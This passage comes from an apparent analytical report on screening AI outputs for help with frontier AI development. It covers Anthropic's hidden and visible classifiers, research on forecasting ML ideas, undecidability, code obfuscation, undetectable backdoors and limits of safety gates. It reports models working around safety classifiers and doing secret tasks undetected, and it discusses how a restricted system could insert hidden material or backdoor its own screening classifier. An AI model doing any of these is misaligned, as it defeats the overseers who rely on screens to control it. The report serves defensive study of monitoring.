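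On balance, the visible version is clearly better for this subject. Help with a frontier training run mostly adds up over weeks of requests, which gives the company time to examine an account. Secrecy would be easier to defend if a single answer could lead directly to a catastrophe. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, calls the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and treats the hidden safeguard as the damaging part.

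### How accurate is it?

Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% is the most precise published number for the frontier-development safeguard. It measures how often the safeguard would act, which is about 300 times in a million requests. Even if all 300 requests were legitimate, the false positive rate would be only about 0.03%, so the estimate puts a ceiling on that rate. It doesn't measure precision or recall. Suppose that 50 of the million requests were dangerous and the safeguard caught 25 of them. The 0.03% figure would still be accurate, but recall would be 50% and precision about 8%.

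Also, the estimate is for the hidden version. Anthropic said it could target that version more narrowly than a visible one, so the estimate may be too low for the replacement.

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. At that time, only the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation caused fallbacks. The frontier-development safeguard was still hidden, so it could have weakened any number of answers without changing this percentage.

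By September 2026 Anthropic was describing frontier development as one of the categories with its lowest false positive rates, but the help page gives no number. The programmers' guide refers to low volumes of false positives, which is a weaker claim because a classifier that rarely blocks anything will produce few false positives even if most of its blocks are mistakes.

Biology is also among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates, yet the same help page advises professional biologists against using Fable, because the classifier stops a large fraction of dual-use questions on subjects such as virology and drug design. Both statements can be true if a false positive means a block that the designers did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a later model, defines the term this way for cybersecurity. By that definition, blocking a legitimate biologist's question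 is not a false positive if the question falls within the area the designers meant to block. The same would apply to a university group's request for help with distributed training. The published ranking is therefore compatible with a good deal of blocked legitimate research.

Outsiders know much more about the cybersecurity classifiers than about the frontier-development safeguard. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outside testers to attack the classifiers. In more than 1,000 hours, the testers found no universal jailbreak, a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. The system cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 both have sections on how well the cybersecurity safeguards resist attack, but their contents pages list no equivalent for frontier development. The only section of the Fable 5 card entirely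 about the frontier-development safeguard covers its effects on Claude's welfare.

### Later models

Anthropic has kept the classifier on Fable 5.1, released in September, and on Fable 5.2. The help page's current examples are distributed training infrastructure, chip design, and writing kernels (the low-level routines that run on a chip) for "certain non-standard chips". Kernels are new to the list and fit the national-security reason well. Pretraining pipelines no longer appear, but these are only examples, so the classifier may still cover them.

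Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that the company doesn't apply the rule to every new model. It also mentions that Anthropic is starting to consider "account trust signals" as it refines its safeguards for the Opus models, which would add a little information about the user to a judgement that is otherwise about text.

| Model | Screened for frontier development? | Which model answers a flagged request in the apps |
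|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, first version | Yes, secretly | Fable 5, deliberately weakened |
| Fable 5, after the June change | Yes, visibly | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | No | Not applicable |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, current version | Yes, visibly | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes, visibly | Opus 5 |

The choice of fallback model matters a great deal, because the screen withholds only the difference in capability between the two models. In June that difference was substantial. On the Diamond subset of FrontierCode, a software engineering test, Fable 5 scored 29.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%.

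Anthropic released Opus 5 in late July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 rates its abilities in AI research and development as comparable to those of Mythos 5, the model underneath Fable 5. Opus 5 has no frontier-development classifier and answers the requests that Fable 5's classifier stops. Users of the original Fable 5 can therefore get help from Opus 5 with very little loss in capability. Judging by Anthropic's comparison, the screen delayed public access to that level of help by about six weeks.

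The delay may still have some value, and Fable 5.1 and 5.2 presumably offer more that is worth withholding. Anthropic says it matches each model's safeguards to its capabilities, and the classifier on Opus 5.5 fits that approach. But the restriction moves to the newest models as they are released, and it doesn't stop any particular kind of knowledge from spreading.

Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a contractual ban on using a model to create competing AI systems is standard across the industry. Such a ban is weaker than a screen because the company has to discover a breach before it can act. Understanding AI judged that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, which would include OpenAI's and Google's. Its example was the question "What is protein?", which briefly triggered a fallback, so the comparison is weak evidence of how those companies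 handle requests to build AI.

### Material that nobody requested

Anthropic designed the classifier for users who ask about listed subjects. If a model inserts material that would help build a successor, the user's request does not show it. A classifier that reads the answer might detect distributed training code in a hospital's scheduling program, but it would probably miss a general optimisation method. Neither the 0.03% estimate nor the September ranking shows how often it would catch such material.

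A visible fallback would have the advantage of warning the user. A hospital engineer told that her scheduling question had triggered a check for frontier AI development would have good reason to look into it. A different model would also write the replacement answer, and it might not have the same motive for adding anything, although two models from one company could well share a fault. Under the hidden version, the same model would give her a weakened answer without warning.

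Anthropic separately tests whether its models can carry out secret tasks alongside their assigned work. It found Mythos 5.1 to be among the most capable models it had tested at doing this undetected, and took the result as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The company's internal monitoring also caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers. Together with a few other kinds of misconduct, these made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and the model appeared to be trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal. This problem differs from a dishonest user or a model that inserts a hidden design, because the user may have made an ordinary request and the model works around the screen to complete it.

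## How well can reviewers predict what a machine-learning idea will do?

Even when an AI's answer plainly describes a new training method, a reviewer applying a measured-gain rule has to judge whether the method would make a model better, and by how much, before anyone has tried it at full size. Researchers make similar judgements when they review papers or decide which experiments to run, so there is a fair amount of evidence on how well they do it.

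### Two committees, the same papers

NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, has twice tested whether its reviewers agree with each other. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) revisit the first experiment, which they ran as the conference's chairs in 2014. They picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two independent committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, one committee alone accepted 21, and the other alone accepted 22. The committees therefore disagreed on 43 papers, and each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

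The 2021 chairs repeated the experiment on 882 papers and got much the same result. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the two sets of committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, compared with about 35% if they had decided at random. They agreed least on which papers to choose for talks or special mention. One set chose 29 and the other chose 25, with only 3 in common.

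The reviewers could also flag papers for ethical concerns. This is closer to screening, because it means picking a few troubling items from many. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22. Again, only 3 papers appeared on both lists.

These experiments measure how often reviewers agree, not how well they predict results. The reviewers read finished papers that included results, so they didn't have to guess whether a method worked. They judged whether it was new, important and well explained, which people can reasonably disagree about. Cortes and Lawrence estimate that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores came from opinions that the other reviewers didn't share. They also point out that two committees could agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if both accepted the papers with the most references. But if every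 paper had a right answer, two committees that disagreed on 23% of papers would have to be wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average.

To test whether reviewers' scores predicted a paper's influence, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later. Among accepted papers, the correlation between scores and citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most-cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones. Part of the difference between the correlations may arise because accepted papers all had high scores, and a narrow range of scores lowers the correlation. Citations also measure influence on other researchers, which a paper can have without making any model more capable.

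### Choosing between two ideas

Foresight is easier to test with a question that an experiment can settle, such as which of two methods will score higher. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built a large set of such questions from conference papers. Both methods in a pair came from the same paper, so the comparison was reasonably fair. Each source paper had to report results on at least three benchmarks (standard tests), and the method that did better on most of them won. A language model wrote descriptions of the methods without their results, and student annotators checked all 1,585 test pairs.

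Twenty-five researchers in language processing then judged 45 of the pairs, with five people on each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22, or 48.9%, no better than tossing a coin. Using the answers of the best expert on each topic, picked with hindsight, raised accuracy only to 60%. Complicated mathematics often misled the experts into choosing the worse method.

The AI system that Wen and colleagues built got 29 of the same 45 pairs right, or 64.4%. It combined a literature search tool with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they had trained further on 6,000 older pairs. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs it scored 77%, while the same model without the extra training scored only about 50%. The system also got 21 of 33 right on unpublished ideas. The two small samples don't prove much, since 21 out of 33 could easily be luck, but the result on the full test set is solid.

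Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, extended the work to 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. They counted an answer as right only if the model picked the better idea whichever one came first, so random answers would score 25%. A small model with 8 billion weights scored 77.1% after training on past pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. The small model did worse when the two ideas were close in performance. On pairs outside language processing, such as speech synthesis and the prediction of molecular properties, it scored 46%, about the same as GPT-5. That second test had no minimum performance gap between the ideas, which probably explains some of the drop. Still, a reviewer screening AI outputs would often have to judge ideas unlike the ones it had learned from.

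More recent models can be very good at comparisons within a single project. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models the early part of each training run's progress curve and a description of a code change that took effect only later in the run. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 ordered all 36 pairs of runs correctly. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point would have been right 46% of the time.

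### From a ranking to a threshold

Screening usually means judging whether a single idea would improve a model by more than a set amount, rather than choosing between two ideas. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that people later published. It notes that most earlier work judges ideas one at a time, and it calls such judgements "not yet reliable".

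Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested whether five leading models could predict how much a code change would affect a program's score. They gave each model a working program for one of eight data-science competitions, its score and a proposed change to its code, and asked for the new score. AI models had written the changes, half of them meant to improve the score and half to make it worse. After exclusions, 269 changes remained.

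Claude Opus 5.5 was the best predictor. It got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, but its predictions accounted for only about half of the variation in outcomes (an R² of 0.49). Its accuracy depended heavily on the task, with an R² of 0.94 for spotting toxic comments and 0.39 for identifying dog breeds.

All five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2. Scaling up every prediction to correct for this would be a mistake, because a forecaster who is unsure should stay close to the average. The published figures imply that each extra unit of change that Opus 5.5 predicted came with only about 0.8 units of actual change (0.49 divided by 0.61, the slope of its predictions against the outcomes). Its predictions were therefore already slightly too far from the average,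 given what it knew.

A forecaster can therefore be quite good at ranking ideas and still make a poor screen. Suppose outcomes and predictions both follow bell curves, with an R² of 0.49. Suppose also that the screen should stop any idea at least two standard deviations better than average, which is about 2.3% of ideas. The forecaster would put two randomly chosen ideas in the right order about 75% of the time.

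| What the forecaster does | Result |
|---|---|
| Flags the 2.3% of ideas with the highest predictions | Catches about a third of the ideas above the threshold |
| Flags enough ideas to catch 80% of those above the threshold | Flags about 15% of all ideas, and seven in eight of these are below the threshold |

The problem gets worse as the threshold rises. About one idea in 740 would pass a threshold of three standard deviations, and flagging that share of ideas would catch only about a sixth of those that pass.

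The same forecaster would be much more useful to a designer than to someone screening outputs. Under the simple model that Bansal and colleagues use, the idea that Opus 5.5 ranks highest in a large batch gives, on average, about 70% of the gain of the best idea in the batch. That is good enough for a designer, who can test the idea and go on to the next one on the list. But a screen fails if it releases the best idea in the batch, however well it ranked the others.

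Breakthroughs are probably harder to score than the bell curves suggest, because reviewers have few examples to learn from. The test by Bansal and colleagues used ordinary changes, such as averaging the predictions of two models. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design machine-learning experiments. Another AI looked for any component that did not already exist in the literature, and found none in 540 submissions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful attempts. Nobody has yet measured how well AI reviewers recognise an AI-made breakthrough before it has been tried, and doing so would be almost impossible with the available data.

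### Small tests and large models

A reviewer could try the idea on a small model instead of guessing, and small trials do help. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a second model choose which of an AI research agent's candidate solutions to run. The agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711. It rose to 0.729 when the second model could also run small pilot experiments.

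However, a small test can give the wrong answer for a large model. Recall that a method's compute-equivalent gain, f(C), is the factor by which it reduces the computation needed to match an old method that uses C FLOP. Suppose that the part of a model's error that training can remove falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ with the old method and as $bC^{-\beta}$ with the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives

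$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every size. If β is larger, the gain grows with the computation.

Even a small difference between α and β matters over a wide enough range. If α/β were 0.9, a figure chosen only for illustration, the gain would grow about fivefold between the small and large training runs compared earlier, which differ by a factor of about 16 million. A method that needed 25% more computation than the old one on the small run would then need less than a quarter as much as the old one on the large run. A reviewer who tested the method only on the small model would conclude that it had failed and release it.

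The transformer's growing advantage over LSTM networks, described earlier, is an example. If the curves that Gundlach and colleagues measured are extended to 2023 training budgets, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the estimated gain from switching to an early version of the transformer is 352-fold. Most of the other improvements they tested gave less than a twofold gain each, and together these showed almost no dependence on scale.

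So a small test would probably have given roughly the right answer for most of these improvements, but a badly wrong one for the transformer. Muon, which carried over from small models to very large ones, fits that pattern. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two scale-dependent changes, one of which is the transformer, account for 88% of the efficiency gains up to 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale.

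The second is a correction to the training recipe, and it shows that small tests can mislead experts about their own work. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* recommended using additional computation mainly to train larger models, with a smaller increase in data. Researchers later found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, and attributed the mistake partly to the small size of the original experiments. The two recipes perform almost equally well at the sizes used in those experiments, but the corrected one is about 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 compute budgets.

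The figure of 352 is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million weights, and small errors in the slope of the LSTM's curve would change the answer considerably. Researchers have also worked far more on scaling transformers than LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which fitted equations to the published results of many different models, concluded that changes in these exponents had contributed very little. However, it had no controlled comparisons, so the direct experiments are better evidence about the transformer.

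*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests that it may partly reflect what developers were looking for. They were building larger and larger models, so they looked for methods that worked well in large models. If that is right, researchers with small budgets might find a different set of improvements, and small tests would be a better guide to those.

A reviewer could also start the large run and forecast the rest from its early results. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 682 real training runs, showing forecasters the first 20% of each run along with its settings and code. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast, the best models scored 0.66 on smooth curves of training error and 0.43 on the noisier curves from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. No method reliably identified the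 runs that would fail.

This is useful to a developer who wants to stop unpromising runs early, but much less useful for screening AI outputs. The reviewer would have to train a frontier model to find out whether an answer was safe to release, because a fifth of the earlier trillion-weight run is 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### Will AI reviewers keep up with AI designers?

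The reviewers may be AI systems too, and improve as the designers do. There is some evidence for this. The trained models of 2025 already did better than experts at choosing between ideas, and in the tests by Bansal and colleagues the strongest general models were also the best predictors. Models also showed no clear bias towards their own ideas. Their predictions for those ideas were only 0.01 standard deviations more optimistic than other models' predictions, which is well within the noise. That is reassuring about honest mistakes, but it is little evidence of how a model would behave if it had a reason to let something through.

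Weston and Foerster (2025) make a broader version of the argument in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. They want developers to build AI that does research with people at every stage, from choosing problems to analysing errors, and expect this to make the research faster and easier to steer. A human reviewer working with such a system might well understand more than either would alone. But the paper is a position paper without measurements, so it doesn't show whether reviewers would keep up.

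TasteVal is a better test because it measures designing and predicting on some of the same tasks. In the design part, a model proposes experiments and a separate AI carries them out. Jaffe and Sherburn compared how much computation each model and the best human expert on each task needed to reach the same scores. The experts needed 2.3 times as much as Opus 5.5. This measure of design skill has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

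In the prediction part, models had to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results. The newest models closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that random variation between runs allows. If the current trend continues, models will not close 90% of that gap until October 2030.

The two measures are in different units, so they don't show that designers are improving many times faster than reviewers. Design skill has doubled only about every 15 months when measured by final score instead of computation. The predictions also had no human baseline. But AI models have overtaken the experts at designing experiments, while their forecasts of the results are still well short of the limit, so progress in one skill doesn't guarantee equal progress in the other.

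That is roughly what one would expect, since a designer doesn't have to predict well. The agents that set the speedrun record could try thousands of variations and keep whatever worked. A reviewer who can't run the experiment has to predict the result from the text.

Reviewers could probably predict much better with better records of past experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, found that knowledge drawn from past experiments made models noticeably better at ranking new experiments in the same research setting, and could help more than switching to a different model. Zhao and colleagues found that showing a forecaster related runs cut its error in predicting training curves by 39%. Such records help least with designs unlike any they contain. Frontier laboratories presumably have the largest collections, and could use them to screen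 their own models' answers.

Training reviewers to agree with experts is a weaker option. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 scored 60%, against an estimated 77% for the researchers. But a reviewer trained to match those preferences would also learn the experts' mistakes, and on the language-processing pairs the experts' votes were no better than chance.

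An accurate AI reviewer would also be dual-use. Foster and colleagues built theirs to speed up machine-learning research, and Wen and colleagues suggest using their predictor to train models that generate better ideas. A company with a very good reviewer would have to restrict access to it, and hiding the software might not be enough. If users can see when the screen blocks an answer, someone who submits a thousand designs can learn which ones the reviewer rates most promising.

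## Can code or a model design hide what it does?

The forecasters who compared machine-learning methods read honest descriptions and ordinary code, but a reviewer of AI outputs may see material disguised to look harmless. A user trying to get past a screen has reason to want that disguise, and so does a system that inserts material. How well a disguise can work is partly a mathematical question. Computer scientists have answered some of it, though their best-known theorems prove less than people often assume.

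### A question that no program can always answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Computer scientists call the problem of telling whether a program will stop the halting problem, and they call it undecidable because no procedure gives the right answer in every case.

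In 1953, Henry Rice extended the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Rice's theorem states that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

For a screen, the forbidden property might be "acts as a general learner", meaning that the program can learn any subject from suitable data. Let P be any program and x any input, and write a new program, Q, that does two things in order:

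1. It runs P on x and ignores the result.
2. It then acts as a general learner.

If P stops on x, Q goes on to the second step and has the forbidden property. If P runs forever, Q never reaches that step and learns nothing. A screen that could always determine whether Q has the property could therefore determine whether P stops on x, for every P and x. Turing proved that no program can do that, so no such screen can exist.

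The theorem applies only to a program's behaviour. A screen can always determine from the text whether a program contains a certain word or loads a certain software library, but this guarantees nothing about what the program does.

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this argument to an AI far more intelligent than any person in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). Their version of Q runs an arbitrary program and then carries out an action that harms people. A procedure that always recognised harmful programs would solve the halting problem, so none exists. They add that, by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether a machine would "display superintelligence", which is close to what a screen for successor systems would need to determine.

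The paper's title overstates its theorem. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. Keeping the machine switched off would prevent all the harm, but it doesn't count as containment because it also prevents harmless actions. The proof also assumes that the machine can run any program and takes in data as complicated as the state of the world. Few of the outputs that a screen examines need to be that general, and a program that schedules hospital appointments, for example, does not.

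### What the theorem leaves open

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) points out that every algorithm for the halting problem fails on infinitely many cases, but that an algorithm can still answer correctly on others. A screen could therefore release only the programs it can show lack a forbidden property, so that no program with that property gets through.

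Such a screen must wrongly block infinitely many harmless programs. If it wrongly blocked only a hundred, someone could put those on an approved list and have a perfect screen, which Rice's theorem rules out. Nobody wants most possible programs, so what matters in practice is how many useful ones the screen blocks, and the theorem has no bearing on that number.

A limit on running time also makes the question decidable. A reviewer can find out what a program does in its first million steps on a given input by running it for that long. But a program may accept a huge number of different inputs, and in general its result can't be predicted much faster than by running it. A training program may show the relevant behaviour only at the end of a run that takes as much compute as training a frontier model.

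In principle, the halting problem is decidable for real computers because their memory is finite. This doesn't help in practice, because even one kilobyte of memory can be in about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver puzzle to show how hard even tiny programs can be to analyze. The puzzle asks how many symbols a machine with a given number of internal states can write before it stops. The record holder with five states stops after 47,176,870 steps. At the time of their paper, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved that they did. An online group settled the last of them in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore answer an undecidable question for every machine of a particular size, though in this case it took decades. Ordinary software is much larger than a five-state machine, but programmers usually write it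 so that other people can follow it, which makes its behavior much easier to work out.

The screen could also require a proof that a program lacks the forbidden property. Searching for a proof may go on forever, but checking a finished one is mechanical, so the program's author could be required to find the proof and the screen would only have to check it. Engineers already prove that some restricted kinds of software behave correctly, for example in train scheduling. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this could work for a superintelligence, because its usefulness depends on its freedom. The approach is more promising for a small program with a narrow job. Somebody would still have to define the forbidden property exactly, and "would help to build a more capable AI" is not yet precise enough to prove or disprove.

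Much of the difficulty of screening would remain even if a screener knew exactly what a program does. The code that trains a hobby model can be nearly the same as the code that trains a frontier model, with nothing hidden in either.

### Scrambled programs

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but people can't understand the code. Companies use simple forms of it to protect their software from copying. Cryptographers wanted to know whether a much stronger form is possible, where someone who reads the code learns no more than someone who can only run the program.

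Cryptographers' ideal is "virtual black box" obfuscation, where an observer can efficiently learn nothing from the scrambled code that they couldn't also learn by giving the program inputs and reading its outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. Their proof uses programs that output a secret when given a working copy of themselves as input. Anyone who has the code, however scrambled, can supply that copy and get the secret, but someone who can only send inputs and read outputs has no copy to send.

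Barak and colleagues proved that some programs cannot be obfuscated, but this gives a reviewer little reassurance. They designed those programs specifically for the proof and left open whether large classes of ordinary programs can be hidden. A reviewer needs to understand the particular program being screened, and the proof gives no method for doing so.

Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal that may be achievable. It guarantees that if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, no efficient test can tell which of them an obfuscated version came from. The obfuscated version reveals no more than any other program of that size with the same function. But it isn't guaranteed to hide any particular information. If a program's function is obvious from every way of writing it, it will be obvious from the obfuscated version too.

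In principle, a guarantee of this kind could help a screen defend against insertion. Suppose a system hides the description of a new architecture in the way it writes a scheduling program, without affecting what the program does. The screen could obfuscate the program before releasing it. The result would be indistinguishable from an obfuscated version of a clean scheduler, padded to the same size, so nobody could efficiently recover the description. However, the customer would receive code that no one could maintain, and obfuscation would not remove any harmful function that the program performs.

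Both definitions of obfuscation concern what the code reveals beyond its behaviour, so they don't settle what a reviewer could learn by running the program. A program that trains a model reads data, adjusts a large set of numbers and gradually makes fewer errors. A reviewer could see much of this on a small machine without understanding any of the code.

Testing works badly when the function appears only on rare inputs. If a program misbehaves on a fraction q of its inputs, n random tests all miss it with probability

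$(1-q)^n$

A million tests would have about a 0.1% chance of finding a function that appears on one input in a billion. A small test would also miss a function that appears only in a very large or very long run, and the reviewer can't afford a run like that.

Heavily scrambled code is also easy to notice. A customer who asks for a scheduling program expects readable code, and a screen can block code that nobody can read. If a user asks for scrambled training code, a screen that checks requests can treat that one as a warning. The system can insert material without such a request, but its output still has to pass for normal work. Readable code that does something other than what it appears to do is therefore a bigger problem for a screen than unreadable code.

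### Backdoors in trained models

A trained model is a huge list of numbers, so nobody expects to understand it by reading it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies what a dishonest maker can hide there. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The model is accurate on all the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

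They proved two main results. One applies to any classifier, but only when the tester can just send it inputs and see its answers, not look inside. Such a tester can't feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, a cryptographic way to show who wrote a message.

The results are narrower for a tester who can inspect all the weights and the training data. They cover two simple types of network that start from random features, one using random Fourier features and the other with a single hidden layer. The dishonest maker trains the network in the normal way on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. No efficient test can then tell the backdoored network from a clean one, assuming that certain problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm. These problems involve lattices for the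 first type of network and finding hidden structure in random data for the second. The result doesn't automatically extend to a modern language model, whose training changes far more than the last layer.

In both cases the hidden behaviour is a changed classification. Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that someone can hide a general learner in a loan model, which seems much harder because general ability usually takes a great many weights. Their work applies more directly to the screen itself, since a screening classifier approves or rejects outputs much as the bank's model approves or rejects loans. If a company lets a restricted system train that classifier, the system could in theory build in a way to get any output approved by changing it slightly, and ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal it.

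Goldwasser and colleagues also considered ways to disarm a backdoor without finding it, each of which has a serious limit:

- The client can demand proof that the maker carried out the training correctly, with random numbers that the client supplied. This works when the client chose the procedure and is only renting computing power. It is much harder to apply when the client also relies on the maker's expertise, as somebody does who asks an AI for a training recipe.
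- The client can train the model a little more. The backdoors based on digital signatures can survive this.
- The client can add random noise to each input before the model sees it. This can cancel small secret changes, but the client needs to know roughly how large they are, and too much noise ruins the model.

Backdoors that come from tampered training data are easier to defend against in one respect, which is that a defender can sometimes learn the secret trigger too. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model to recognise a trigger, the same training can teach a defender's model to recognise it, provided the defender has full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used. Kaneko's experiments on four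 language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit the theory, since the defender could learn secrets that were simple enough for the attacker to install, and neither could learn cryptographically hard ones.

A screen would usually lack the labelled examples. Kaneko suggests that defenders might get them by attacking their own models or by studying an incident afterwards, and notes that reconstructing a trigger is different from detecting that a backdoor exists. The result also excludes the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, which enter through the random numbers and not through the labels. (Traits can also pass from one model to another through data that looks meaningless, a separate problem.)

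### A screen that has to work many times

A screen that makes few mistakes may still fail if it makes enough decisions. Arsenios Scrivens studied an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, with a gate that accepts or rejects each one. At step n, the gate accepts a share $\delta_n$ of the unsafe changes it could meet and a share $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ of the safe ones. For a screen that flags unsafe changes, $\delta_n$ is one minus recall, and $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ is one minus the false positive rate.

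Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, sets two conditions. The sum of all the $\delta_n$ must stay finite, which leaves a real chance that no unsafe change ever gets through. The sum of all the $\mathrm{TPR}_n$ must grow without limit, so that the system can keep improving. When safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that some unsafe changes look just like safe ones, the two shares obey

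$\mathrm{TPR}_n \le C\,\delta_n^{\beta}$

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. To accept fewer unsafe changes, the gate has to accept fewer safe ones that resemble them. Scrivens proves that if δ falls steadily enough to satisfy the first condition (faster than 1/n, as a power of n), the second condition fails, and the gate ends up blocking nearly every improvement. A gate could meet both conditions on a few unusual schedules in which δ falls more slowly.

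A companion formula doesn't require an infinite number of steps. Suppose the gate gives every change a score, and that the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are Δ standard deviations apart. The best possible gate then has

$\mathrm{TPR} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\delta) + \Delta\right)$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With Δ = 1 and a total allowance of 1 spread over a million steps, δ is one in a million, and the gate can accept only about 87 out of a million safe changes.

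The same formula works for the imaginary screen that caught 16 of 20 dangerous answers a day, missing four, while blocking 1% of legitimate answers. Suppose the company wants it to miss only one of the year's 7,300 dangerous answers.

| Distance between safe and dangerous answers (Δ) | Legitimate answers blocked |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% |
| 2 | 95% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 4 | 36% |
| 5 | 9% |

The original classifier's error rates correspond to a Δ of about 3.2, so it would have to block about 68% of legitimate answers. Scores on real text won't follow bell curves exactly, and the result depends heavily on the extreme ends of the curves. But the calculation shows why better information about an answer, which increases Δ, helps much more than a stricter threshold.

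Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested the theory in simulations. The main test used a controller with 240 parameters that steered a simulated robot around three circular obstacles. Random changes to the parameters were safe about 19% of the time. All 18 classifier configurations that Scrivens tried failed to meet the two conditions. One simple network accepted 42% of the safe changes and 37% of the unsafe ones, which is hardly better than guessing. Another, which Scrivens retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. A deep network that classified its training examples perfectly still accepted many unsafe changes in the test. Classifiers also failed on three standard simulated robots.

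Any classifier whose error rate stays constant above zero fails this standard, however small the rate, because the errors add up without limit over infinitely many steps. In a separate test with artificial data and Δ = 2, the best classifier accepted 86% of the safe cases and 18.5% of the unsafe ones, which also counted as a failure. The experiments therefore add less to the theorem than "all 18 failed" suggests.

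These tests are also only loosely relevant to text and code. The classifiers received lists of 240 numbers, or summaries of them, and in the three simulated robots the averages of the safe and unsafe changes were less than a tenth of a standard deviation apart. Code has names, structure and a purpose that a reader can often work out. The changes were random rather than chosen to fool the gate, so a real adversary could do better against a classifier than these tests indicate. The experiments include a large language model with 7.6 billion weights, but only to test Scrivens's alternative to classifiers.

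The theory transfers somewhat better than the experiments. Scrivens restricts the formal results to continuous parameters and leaves the discrete case for later work. But the inequality would hold for text if every answer a legitimate user might get could also help a dangerous project. Some machine-learning code comes close to meeting this condition, such as the program that removes duplicate web pages.

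Scrivens's alternative is to accept a change only if it is guaranteed to be safe. If a controller keeps a safe distance m from every obstacle, and a change of size s can alter its path by at most L × s, then any change smaller than m/L is safe. In the main simulation, this gate accepted all 500 of the tiny changes proposed, and none was unsafe. Scrivens estimated L from trial changes and multiplied the largest value by 2.5 as a margin. Even so, in a harder test with a simulated arm, one of five runs accepted six unsafe changes. For the language model, L was again an estimate, and safety was defined by a list of 10 prompts. With 50 prompts, the model no longer passed every safety check at the end. This method would be difficult to use in a screen because it isn't clear what distance from danger would mean for a piece of training code.

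### AI that reads finished programs

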